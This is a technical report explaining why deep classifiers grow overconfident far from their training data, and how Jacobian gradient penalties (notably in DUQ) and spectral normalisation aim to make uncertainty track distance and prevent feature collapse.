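# Jacobian Penalties and Spectral Normalisation for Distance-Aware Uncertainty in Deep Classifiers

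## Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

A deep classifier is a neural network that gives each of a fixed set of classes a probability for a given input. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. Confidence is often a fair guide to whether the answer is right when the input resembles the training data, but it can be badly misleading for kinds of input that never occurred in training. A network trained only on handwritten digits must still divide its probability among the ten digits when the input is a picture of a shoe, and it may put nearly all of it on one of them. Jacobian penalties and spectral normalisation are two ways of training a network so that its uncertainty rises as inputs move away from the training data. Both act on the network's features, which are the intermediate values it computes before producing the probabilities.

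A system that can hand cases over, such as a diagnostic system that refers unfamiliar scans to a doctor, needs a number that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. One established method is to train a deep ensemble, which is several networks with different random initial weights, and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network. The methods in this report are meant to provide a similar measure from one network in one forward pass (a single run from input to output).

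### Softmax and the decision boundary

A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an input x into a feature vector f(x), often several hundred numbers long. The output layer then computes a score for each class k, called a logit, by taking the inner product of f(x) with a weight vector for that class. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

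With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives each class a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives the leading class 0.88, and a difference of 10 gives it 0.99995. The logits are equal on the decision boundary, and their difference grows in proportion to the distance of f(x) from it. The formula has no term for where the training data lie. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, identify this as the reason an ordinary classifier's confidence does not follow an input's distance from the data.

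The usual illustration of the problem is the two moons dataset, an artificial set of points in the plane that form two interlocking half-moons, one per class. A good measure of uncertainty would be low on the moons and high everywhere else. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a softmax network on this dataset and found it certain everywhere except in a narrow band along the decision boundary. Even a point far from both moons gets a confident label simply because it is on one side of the boundary. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) found that a deep ensemble did no better, because its members all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary and so did not disagree away from it.

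*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1. ReLU units return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network made of them divides the input space into finitely many convex, flat-sided regions. Within each region the logits have the form Vx + a, where V is a fixed matrix and a is a fixed vector. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one of them and never leaves. Each logit then changes linearly with α at its own rate, so the gaps between logits grow without limit and the probability of the leading class tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two rows of V are identical, which ordinary training is very unlikely to violate. Dividing all the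 logits by a constant, a common fix for overconfidence, does not change the limit.

Hein and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between fixed limits. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates as the input moves towards infinity. This prevents the high confidence at infinity that Hein and colleagues found, but a classifier can still be overconfident about an unfamiliar image at a moderate distance from its training data.

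### Two kinds of uncertainty

Softmax probabilities are good at capturing aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a carelessly written 3 may look just like an 8, and no number of extra examples will settle which digit the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives it a working definition: a quantity that is high at a previously unseen x and falls once x joins the training set and the model is updated.

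Mukhoti and colleagues also trained five softmax networks on the same one-dimensional data and measured the entropy of each network's output, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. All five gave high entropy at ambiguous points inside the data, but in a gap with no training data, the entropy could be high in one network and low in another. High entropy is therefore a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but low entropy is a poor indicator of whether the input is familiar.

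Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but recent papers have criticised this definition. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All the training data fall in the first region, where labels are coin flips. The label in the second region depends on a hidden bit, about which the first region carries no information. A million more training examples from the first region would leave the uncertainty about the second at exactly one bit, while a single observation in the second would remove it. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the standard measure, which is the information a label would give about the hidden bit, but not epistemic at all by the textbook definition. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource,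 and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would drop the two-way split as too coarse. The working definition of Mukhoti and colleagues still holds in Young's example, because it is based on what happens when the unfamiliar input itself is added to the data. An input far from the training set is often like one in Young's second region.

A common Bayesian approach measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of network weights that remain plausible given the data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this spread shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. When they fitted a Bayesian output layer for three classes on top of a trained network, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew. Measuring an input's distance from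 the training data directly is one way to avoid this problem.

### Distance awareness and the worst case

A model is distance-aware if its uncertainty grows as inputs get farther from the training data. Liu and colleagues defined this property and argued for it in 2020, then expanded the argument in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022).

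The argument starts from a loss function that rewards honest probabilities, such as the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Inside the region that the training data cover, the model can learn the true probabilities. Outside it the data place no restriction on what the labels might be, so Liu and colleagues ask for the prediction whose loss is smallest in the worst case. Suppose there are ten classes. A prediction that puts 0.99 on one class and shares the rest equally has a loss of 6.8 if one of the other nine turns out to be true. The uniform prediction, 0.1 for each class, has a loss of 2.3 whatever happens. Any departure from uniformity lowers some class below 0.1, and the worst case is then that class. The uniform prediction is thus the unique best choice, and Liu and colleagues prove the same for a broad family of losses that includes the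 squared-error measure known as the Brier score. Over the whole input space the best prediction is the mixture

p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) · P(familiar) + (1/K) · P(unfamiliar)

where K is the number of classes.

To use this formula, a model must estimate the probability that x is familiar, and it can base that estimate on the distance from x to the training data. Liu and colleagues call a prediction distance-aware if some summary u(x) of its uncertainty satisfies u(x) = v(d(x)), where v is a monotonic function and d(x) is the average distance from x to the training data under a suitable metric.

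The first step is a proof, but it rests on the pessimistic assumptions that the true label is always the one most damaging to the model and that all classes differ completely in meaning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with a class for trucks should give a better answer than a uniform prediction when shown a pickup truck. The second step is an informal argument that familiarity requires some notion of distance. It depends heavily on what counts as a "suitable" distance, since distance between raw pixels may have little to do with what an image shows. Averaging the distance, as the definition does, is also awkward. If the data form two tight clusters at −1 and +1 on a line, the empty midpoint and both clusters have the same average distance of 1 from the data. Practical methods instead use the distance to the nearest data or the nearest class.

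Liu and colleagues split the task in two. The output layer must turn distance between feature vectors into uncertainty, and the feature extractor must keep distances between features meaningfully related to distances between inputs.

### Output layers that read distance

The first kind of layer compares the features with a central point for each class. DUQ, the method van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020 and trained with a penalty on the Jacobian, computes for every class c the kernel value

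K_c = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

where e_c is the class centroid, a running average of that class's transformed features, W_c is a learned matrix, n is the length of the centroid vector and σ sets the scale. With σ = 0.1, the value used in their image experiments, a mean squared distance of 0.01 per coordinate gives K_c = 0.61 and one of 0.09 gives 0.011. The predicted class is the one with the largest value. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values need not add up to 1, so all of them can be close to zero, and such an input fits no known class. There is a price in interpretation. *probly* (2026) describes DUQ's largest kernel value as a measure of total uncertainty with no division into two kinds, and Mukhoti and colleagues observe that an ambiguous input midway between two centroids can look as remote as an unfamiliar one.

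A Gaussian process compares an input with individual training points. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. Observing data narrows the distribution near those data and leaves it wide elsewhere. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two feature vectors, and a single noise-free training point, the remaining variance is 1 − exp(−d²), which is zero at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. An exact calculation for N training points takes time proportional to N³, so SNGP and DUE use approximations. SNGP, from Liu and colleagues, uses a fixed set of random cosine functions. DUE, from van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2021, summarises the data by a small number of learned points. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the middle of the training data, SNGP's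 uncertainty in the gap was wide after a thousand training points but as narrow as over the data after a million, while DUE's stayed wide.

DDU, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, leaves the softmax layer in place and adds a density estimate after training. It fits one Gaussian per class, using the mean and covariance of that class's training feature vectors. DDU treats a new input as epistemically uncertain if its features have low density under the mixture of these Gaussians, and it measures ambiguity separately with the entropy of the softmax output. The related Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class mean, in units of the features' spread.

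### Measuring detection

Researchers test all these layers mainly by out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of telling from an uncertainty score whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. In a typical test, they train a classifier on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and mix images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) into the test data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguishes far OOD inputs, which are very unlike the training data, from near OOD inputs, which are easily confused with it and much harder to detect.

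A detector can flag an input as unfamiliar when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. Each threshold gives one rate of correct alarms and one rate of false alarms, and the ROC curve plots the correct rate against the false rate for every threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three unfamiliar ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the nine possible pairs, eight are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Even when the AUROC is high, some unfamiliar inputs can get low scores. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it against pictures of clothing and obtained an AUROC of 0.97, yet some of the clothing pictures had very low uncertainty.

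### Feature collapse

The output layers described above all use only f(x). If the feature extractor maps an unfamiliar input to the same place as familiar ones, the distance to the nearest centroid is small, the Gaussian process has low variance and the fitted density is high. The output layer cannot detect that the input is unfamiliar because the feature extractor has already discarded the information that distinguishes it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this problem feature collapse in 2020.

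The clearest illustration is in a 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, where the task is to separate two round clusters of points in the plane. They laid a grid of unrelated points around the clusters and marked one of them, well away from both classes, with a star. They then plotted where a trained, unconstrained feature extractor mapped all the points. It had squashed the plane almost to a single line and placed the star on top of class data. No layer that relies on distance in feature space could then detect that the star was far from the training data. A second network, with residual connections and spectral normalisation, kept the relative positions of the points largely intact.

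Liu and colleagues tested the two requirements separately on the two moons dataset. A Gaussian process on top of unconstrained features still gave high confidence in regions away from the data, as did spectral normalisation with an ordinary output layer. Confidence was lower away from the moons only when the network had both spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process.

The same failure occurs with images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SV-DKL, an existing method that puts a Gaussian process on learned features, on CIFAR-10 with an unconstrained network. It classified 93.6% of test images correctly, but its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.498, no better than chance. With a constrained network, the AUROC was 0.959. The AUROC of GPDNN, a similar method, rose from 0.876 to 0.958. These comparisons also changed the architecture, from a VGG network without residual connections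 to a Wide ResNet that has them, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the constraint. They still show that a network can be accurate on its own classes while its features are useless for recognising inputs from outside them.

### Why training invites collapse

A classification loss depends on the features only through the predicted label. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example in which each input has two coordinates, both drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the label is the sign of the first, apart from occasional noise. The best possible classifier ignores the second coordinate, so it treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although (1, 1000) is a thousand standard deviations from anything in the data. Discarding the second coordinate does not increase the training loss and may even help training, because the network then has less irrelevant variation to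 fit. But the training data cannot show whether an extreme value of that coordinate should affect the classifier's confidence. The coordinate might be a blood value, where an abnormal reading matters, or something irrelevant, such as the temperature on a distant planet.

The training objective of a Gaussian process layer also favours features that are close together. It contains a complexity penalty, the logarithm of the determinant of K + s²I, where K holds the kernel values between training points, I is the identity matrix and s² is the noise variance. For two training points and s² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² = 1.21 if their features are far apart (kernel value 0) and 1.21 − 1 = 0.21 if their features coincide (kernel value 1). The inputs to an ordinary Gaussian process are fixed, but a trainable feature extractor can move them, so training lowers the penalty by pulling features together.

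More recent networks have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tried to detect dogs. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Increasing scale helps, but slowly. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar features using the correct labels, which no real detector has. On a hard test set built around ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a curved boundary might separate some features that a linear one cannot.

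### The Jacobian and the bi-Lipschitz condition

Preventing collapse means controlling how features respond to changes in the input, and the Jacobian describes that response. It is the matrix J(x) whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of feature i with respect to input coordinate j. For a small step ε,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + J(x) ε

A feature extractor with two inputs and two features might compute f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0.8x₁ + x₂). Its Jacobian is the same everywhere, with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). A step of (1, 1) in the input changes the features by (1.8, 1.8), so the matrix stretches that direction by a factor of 1.8. A perpendicular step of (1, −1) changes them by (0.2, −0.2), so the matrix shrinks that direction by a factor of 0.2. These two factors are the singular values of the matrix. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that stay perpendicular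 when it stretches or shrinks them.

Two norms summarise the size of a matrix. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 1.8. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(1 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 1) = √3.28 ≈ 1.81. The squared singular values have the same sum, 3.24 + 0.04 = 3.28.

The remaining definitions concern pairs of inputs at any distance from each other. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. In the example the smallest such L is 1.8, and for a differentiable function on the whole input space it is the upper limit of the spectral norm of J(x) over all x. A function is bi-Lipschitz if it also has a positive lower bound:

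L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The example satisfies this with L₁ = 0.2 and L₂ = 1.8. The upper bound enforces smoothness, which keeps trivial changes in the input from causing large changes in the features and helps the network generalise. The lower bound preserves sensitivity to differences between inputs, which rules out collapse. Smoothness alone does not prevent collapse, since a function that sends every input to the same point satisfies any Lipschitz bound. Replacing 0.8 with 1 in the example changes the singular values to 2 and 0. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) then both map to (4, 4), so no output layer can give them different predictions.

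Sensitivity is also harder to establish from the Jacobian than smoothness is. A function whose Jacobian maps no nonzero direction to zero sends nearby inputs to different points, but it can still send distant inputs to the same point. For example, the function t ↦ (cos t, sin t), which winds a line around a circle, has a Jacobian of norm 1 everywhere but sends 0 and 2π to the same point.

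## Penalising the Jacobian from both sides

Training can influence a network's Jacobian through a loss term that depends on it. Most such terms shrink the Jacobian, which makes the network smoother but does not prevent feature collapse. DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty raises the loss when the gradient is too small as well as when it is too large.

### The first gradient penalties

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted small changes in an input to leave a network's outputs alone, so that good performance on the training set would carry over to new data. They added a second term to the ordinary loss L, which gives an objective of the form

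L(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

Here y is the true label, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (the vector of its partial derivatives) and λ is the penalty weight. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives, has to run twice, first to find the input gradient and then to find how that gradient depends on the network's weights. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) lists this as the earliest known penalty on large input derivatives. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, describe several independent rediscoveries, including their own. Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the derivatives by hand and tested only small networks. Modern software computes the derivatives automatically for networks hundreds of layers deep.

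The gradient of the loss is an indirect measure of how a network responds to its input. For a softmax classifier trained with the log loss, Varga and colleagues show that

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is now a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If there are two classes and the true one gets a probability of 0.99, the entries of p − y are −0.01 and 0.01. The penalty is then close to zero even if J is fairly large. Varga and colleagues also compared penalties on the probabilities with penalties on the logits and preferred the logits, partly because softmax flattens out at confident predictions and leaves little gradient for training to use. DUQ's kernel values flatten out in a similar way.

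These early penalties all push derivatives towards zero. So do contractive autoencoders, which learn compressed representations of their inputs under a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian. *DREG* (2026), a layer-by-layer variant, is also meant to suppress excessive sensitivity. Such penalties can make a classifier generalise better or resist small malicious changes to its input, but they are smallest when the Jacobian is zero.

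### A target of one

The idea of keeping a gradient's norm near a positive value came from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network learns to produce artificial data by competing with a second network. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network is a critic D that gives each input a score. Training raises the critic's average score on real data relative to its average score on generated data. The gap between these averages measures the distance between the two distributions if the critic's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Without that limit, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up its scores.

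The original method kept the critic within the limit by clipping every weight to a small interval. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping led to critics that were too simple and to training gradients that exploded or vanished. They replaced it with the penalty

λ (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

and used λ = 10 in all their experiments. They evaluated it at random points x̂ on straight lines between real and generated examples, because enforcing the limit everywhere was not feasible.

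A limit of 1 justifies penalising only gradients above 1. Penalising gradients below 1 also makes sense because, as Gulrajani and colleagues prove, the ideal critic's gradient has norm exactly 1 almost everywhere along the lines that match real examples with generated ones, under mild conditions. A smaller gradient therefore suggests that the critic is not yet ideal. They also compared the two-sided penalty with a one-sided version on randomly chosen architectures. The two-sided version produced the better image-quality score in 100 trials and the one-sided version in 77, a difference that was not statistically significant.

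This is weak support for using a two-sided penalty in a classifier, because the theorem is about critics and no similar result shows that the best classifier has a gradient norm of 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues borrowed the form of the penalty for a different purpose, to keep features sensitive, and acknowledged that their explanation of why it works was partly speculative.

### What each penalty does to a gradient

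Let g be the norm of the gradient at some input. A one-sided penalty is zero whenever g is at most 1, and a two-sided penalty is zero only when g equals 1. The papers on GANs and DUQ also differ in whether they square the norm before subtracting 1. With λ = 1, the four versions take these values:

| Penalty | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, Gulrajani and colleagues: max(0, g − 1)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
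| One-sided, van Amersfoort and colleagues: max(0, g² − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Two-sided, Gulrajani and colleagues: (g − 1)² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-sided, van Amersfoort and colleagues: (g² − 1)² | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 9 |

A constant function has zero penalty under either one-sided form. If a network outputs 5 for every input, its gradient is zero everywhere, so the penalty is max(0, 0 − 1) = 0. Under either two-sided form, the same network has a penalty of 1. A classifier must vary somewhere to tell its classes apart, but it can be flat over large regions, and a one-sided penalty does not discourage this.

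Squaring the norm changes how strongly the penalty acts on steep and flat functions. The penalty affects the weights during training through its derivative with respect to g, which is 2(g − 1) for the first two-sided version and 4g(g² − 1) for the second. At g = 0.1 these derivatives are about −1.8 and −0.4, and at g = 2 they are 2 and 24. The squared version therefore acts very strongly on steep functions and only weakly on nearly flat ones. Preventing collapse requires the opposite, because a collapsed network's gradient is too small.

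The code released with DUQ (van Amersfoort, 2020) does not square the norm. Its training programs for all three of the paper's datasets compute (g − 1)², as Gulrajani and colleagues do. Gao and Zeng (2021) reran this code for a student course report and obtained image benchmark results close to the published ones, so the published results may well have come from the unsquared version. Anyone who implements DUQ from the paper's formula will get a penalty that behaves noticeably differently.

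### How DUQ trains a classifier

DUQ is a modern form of the radial basis function (RBF) network, a design popular in the 1990s. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) explains that an RBF network responds strongly only to inputs near one of its centroids. Older RBF networks usually set their centroids by clustering the data, for example with k-means. But DUQ measures distance between learned features, so its centroids must be updated as training changes those features.

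For each image, the feature extractor computes f(x). In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the extractor is a ResNet-18, a standard residual network, which produces 512 features. DUQ then multiplies the features by a separate learned matrix W_c for each class, so each class can weight the features differently. With the default settings, each matrix is 512 by 512, and the ten matrices add about 2.6 million weights to the network.

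The transformed features W_c f(x) and the centroids e_c give the kernel values K_c defined earlier. To train the network, DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the log losses. This is the binary cross-entropy

L = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

where y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three classes, the true one has a kernel value of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 and 0.05. The loss is 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.38. If the image were far from every centroid, with all three values at 0.01, the loss would be 4.6, nearly all of it from the true class.

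The loss falls as an image moves towards its own centroid and away from the others. It would be smallest if every image of a class had identical transformed features. As Gao and Zeng point out, this makes DUQ itself prone to feature collapse, so it needs a penalty.

Each training step has two parts. The network first updates the feature extractor and the class matrices by gradient descent while the centroids stay fixed. It then updates the centroids with a moving average:

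N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ)n_c

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) Σ_i W_c f(x_i)

e_c = m_c / N_c

n_c is the number of images of class c in the current batch, and the sum runs over those images. N_c and m_c are running averages of the count and of the summed features, so m_c/N_c is an average feature vector. In van Amersfoort's code γ is 0.999, which moves a centroid about a thousandth of the way towards the current batch's class mean at each step. With batches of 128 images, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 390 steps, and the weight of an old batch in the average falls to 37% of its initial value after roughly two and a half passes. Because the centroids move slowly, the feature extractor has a stable target. The code also applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so limits how far the loss can push the classes apart.

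With the penalty included, the full training objective in the paper is

L + λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²

averaged over the images in a batch. DUQ evaluates the penalty at the training images themselves, whereas Gulrajani and colleagues evaluated theirs between real and generated examples.

### Why the sum of the kernels

Feature collapse happens in f(x), so penalising the Jacobian of f(x) would be the most direct remedy. Penalising the Jacobian of the vector of kernel values is another option. Both take a lot of computation, because backpropagation computes the gradient of one number at a time. A full Jacobian takes 512 backward passes for the features of the ResNet-18, or ten for the kernel values. The sum of the kernels is a single number, so its gradient takes only one. Random projections, which estimate the size of a full Jacobian from a few passes, are a possible compromise.

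The saving comes at the price of a much less direct constraint. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ Σ_c K_c = −J(x)ᵀ Σ_c (K_c / nσ²) W_cᵀ (W_c f(x) − e_c)

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the features, n is the length of a centroid vector and σ is the length scale. The penalty acts on J(x) only after multiplying it by a vector that depends on the kernel values and on the distances to the centroids. If that vector is short, the gradient can be small even when the features respond strongly to the input.

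### A one-dimensional example

A simple case shows how far apart the two gradients can be. The results in this example are derivations from the kernel formula and do not come from an experiment. Let the input be a single number x, let the feature be wx for some positive w, and place one centroid at 0. With length scale s,

K = exp(−(wx)² / (2s²))

The slope of the feature is w everywhere, so w measures its sensitivity directly. The slope of the kernel is

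dK/dx = −(w²x / s²) K

The kernel's slope is zero at the centroid for any w. Its size rises to a maximum of 0.607 · w/s at a distance of s/w, then falls towards zero. With w = 1 and s = 0.1, the length scale in DUQ's image experiments, the size of the slope is 0 at the centroid, 6.07 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.0002 at a distance of 0.5. The feature's slope is 1 at all three points.

A penalty on K can therefore raise or lower w, making the feature more or less sensitive. For a training point at x = 0.1 with w = 1, the kernel's slope is 6.07, far above the target of 1. Reducing the slope to 1 while keeping the point close to its centroid means lowering w to 0.32. At x = 0.002, the slope is only 0.2 when w = 1, and w has to rise to 2.24 to bring the slope up to 1.

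The second case may explain how DUQ's penalty counteracts collapse in practice. Once training has brought most images close to their centroids, the kernel is nearly flat at those images, and a two-sided penalty favours steeper features that restore some slope. But exactly at the centroid, no value of w changes the kernel's slope. More than one w can also give the correct slope at a point. At x = 0.1, w = 3.0 also gives a slope of 1, but the kernel value is then 0.01, which would give a high classification loss for a member of the class.

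In this example, a penalty on the feature would have a single solution, w = 1, at every point. A penalty on the kernel would have a different solution at each point, and that solution would also depend on the length scale s. Doubling s halves the kernel's maximum slope without changing the feature.

### Cancellation between classes

Summing the kernels creates a further problem when an input lies between classes. Suppose the feature is simply x, s is 1 and two classes have centroids at −1 and +1. At the midpoint, the first kernel has a slope of −0.607 and the second +0.607, so their sum has a slope of zero even though each kernel changes with the input.

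*ROAD* (2026) describes the same effect in GAN critics that give many scores to each image. A penalty on the gradient of the average score can be zero even when the individual scores are highly sensitive, because their gradients cancel. *ROAD* aims to reduce this sensitivity, so it penalises the full Jacobian of the scores instead. In DUQ, cancellation makes the two-sided penalty too large. The penalty takes its full value of 1 at the midpoint even though the feature responds properly to the input.

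The effect of this cancellation depends on how well the classes separate. With a small length scale, an image close to one centroid has kernel values near zero for all the other classes, so those kernels contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Cancellation therefore mainly affects ambiguous images, which are a minority in most classification datasets.

### A soft constraint at the training points

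*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, overstates the effect of DUQ's penalty in describing it as "enforcing sensitivity to input changes". The penalty is one term in a sum, so a higher penalty can be offset by a lower classification loss. It also applies only at the training images, so the network could meet the target there and be flat a short distance away.

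Varga and colleagues considered this objection for penalties that shrink the gradient. In principle, a network could have small gradients at the training points and change abruptly between them. In their experiments, gradient descent did not find such solutions, and the networks generalised well. This offers some reassurance about smoothness, but does not show whether a network with a gradient norm of 1 at its training points stays sensitive elsewhere.

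In any case, the kernels could not keep such a slope over long distances. Each lies between 0 and 1, so with ten classes their sum cannot change by more than 10. Van Amersfoort's code rescales CIFAR-10 images so that each of the 3,072 pixel values has a standard deviation of roughly 1, which puts two random images about 80 units apart. The average slope of the sum along the line between them is then at most 10/80, or about 0.13. The features have no such upper limit, so a penalty applied directly to them could in principle make them track distance even between images that far apart.

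The rescaling also changes what the target means. The code subtracts a mean from each CIFAR-10 pixel and divides by about 0.2, so a gradient norm of 1 with respect to the rescaled pixels is a norm of about 5 with respect to the original ones. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the code divides by 0.353, and the norm becomes about 2.8. A target of 1 is therefore a convention that depends on the units, and there is no reason to expect it to be best for every dataset.

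### Batch normalisation and residual blocks

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread over the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Gulrajani and colleagues left it out of their critic because their penalty relies on each output depending on a single input. They recommended layer normalisation, which uses only the values from one example.

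DUQ's image networks keep batch normalisation, so each image in a batch affects the kernel values of the others. Van Amersfoort's code sums the kernel values over the whole batch and differentiates the total with respect to each image, so each gradient also includes that image's effect on the rest of the batch. Without batch normalisation, this would give exactly the gradient in the formula.

*Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (2021) reports a conflict between gradient penalties and batch normalisation in a small test. An RBF network had to distinguish two round clusters of points from a background of uniformly scattered ones, and it wrongly assigned low uncertainty to some of the scattered points. A gradient penalty partly reduced this problem, but with batch normalisation added, more of the scattered points had low uncertainty. On real images, DUQ's penalty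 still improved detection on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation in place, though the conflict could make the penalty less effective.

Gao and Zeng raise a different concern about residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). In one dimension, if the slope of a block had to be 1 or −1, the slope of g would have to be 0 or −2, so the block could do little except copy its input. This is not a serious problem for DUQ, because it penalises only the gradient of the final kernel sum, not each block separately. Individual blocks can stretch or shrink their inputs as long as the whole network comes close to the target.

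### Choosing the penalty weight

The weight λ controls the balance between classification and the gradient target. Accuracy on held-out images is a poor basis for choosing λ because the penalty slightly lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the most accurate choice would be no penalty at all. Tuning λ to best detect a particular set of unfamiliar images requires examples of unfamiliar data in advance, and the chosen value may suit only those examples.

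For Fashion-MNIST, Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ using one unfamiliar dataset and tested the result on another. According to comments in the code, they first selected the length scale by validation accuracy without the penalty. They then compared seven values of λ from 0 to 1 by how well each network detected NotMNIST, a collection of letters in different typefaces. This left MNIST's handwritten digits as a separate test.

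For CIFAR-10 they used a criterion that needs no OOD data. It asks how well the network's uncertainty separates its own mistakes from its correct answers:

1. Set aside part of the training data for validation. The released code sets aside 20%, or 10,000 images.
2. Train a network on the remaining images for each candidate value of λ.
3. Record each validation image's largest kernel value and whether the predicted class is correct.
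4. Compute the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from correct ones, with a low kernel value counting as high uncertainty, and choose the λ with the highest result.

This criterion favours networks that are uncertain when they are likely to be wrong. That is useful, but it is only a substitute for measuring how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs. Many mistakes on familiar data come from ambiguous images that lie between known classes, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. An unfamiliar image, however, may land on a class centroid because of feature collapse. A value of λ that works well for ambiguous images may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar ones, and the validation data contain no unfamiliar images to test this.

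The best weight also varies considerably between tasks. Van Amersfoort's code uses 1.0 for two moons. Gao and Zeng give 0.05 as the best published value for Fashion-MNIST and use 0.5 for CIFAR-10. *probly* fixes the weight at 0.5 and the length scale at 0.1 in its benchmark, which makes the comparison easier to reproduce but may understate DUQ's performance on a new dataset. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats a warning that the reliability of single-pass uncertainty methods depends on the architecture and training choices.

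The same penalty weight can have different effects in different implementations. The paper's formula sums the classification loss over the classes, whereas the released code averages it. With ten classes, the averaged loss is a tenth as large, so a weight of 0.5 in the code has the same relative effect as a weight of 5 in the formula. With a hundred classes, the same 0.5 would correspond to 50.

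## What a constraint on the Jacobian's size leaves free

DUQ's penalty is meant to keep features sensitive to changes in the input, but it controls only the length of a single gradient vector. Van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves pointed out that the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient, so feature collapse is still mathematically possible.

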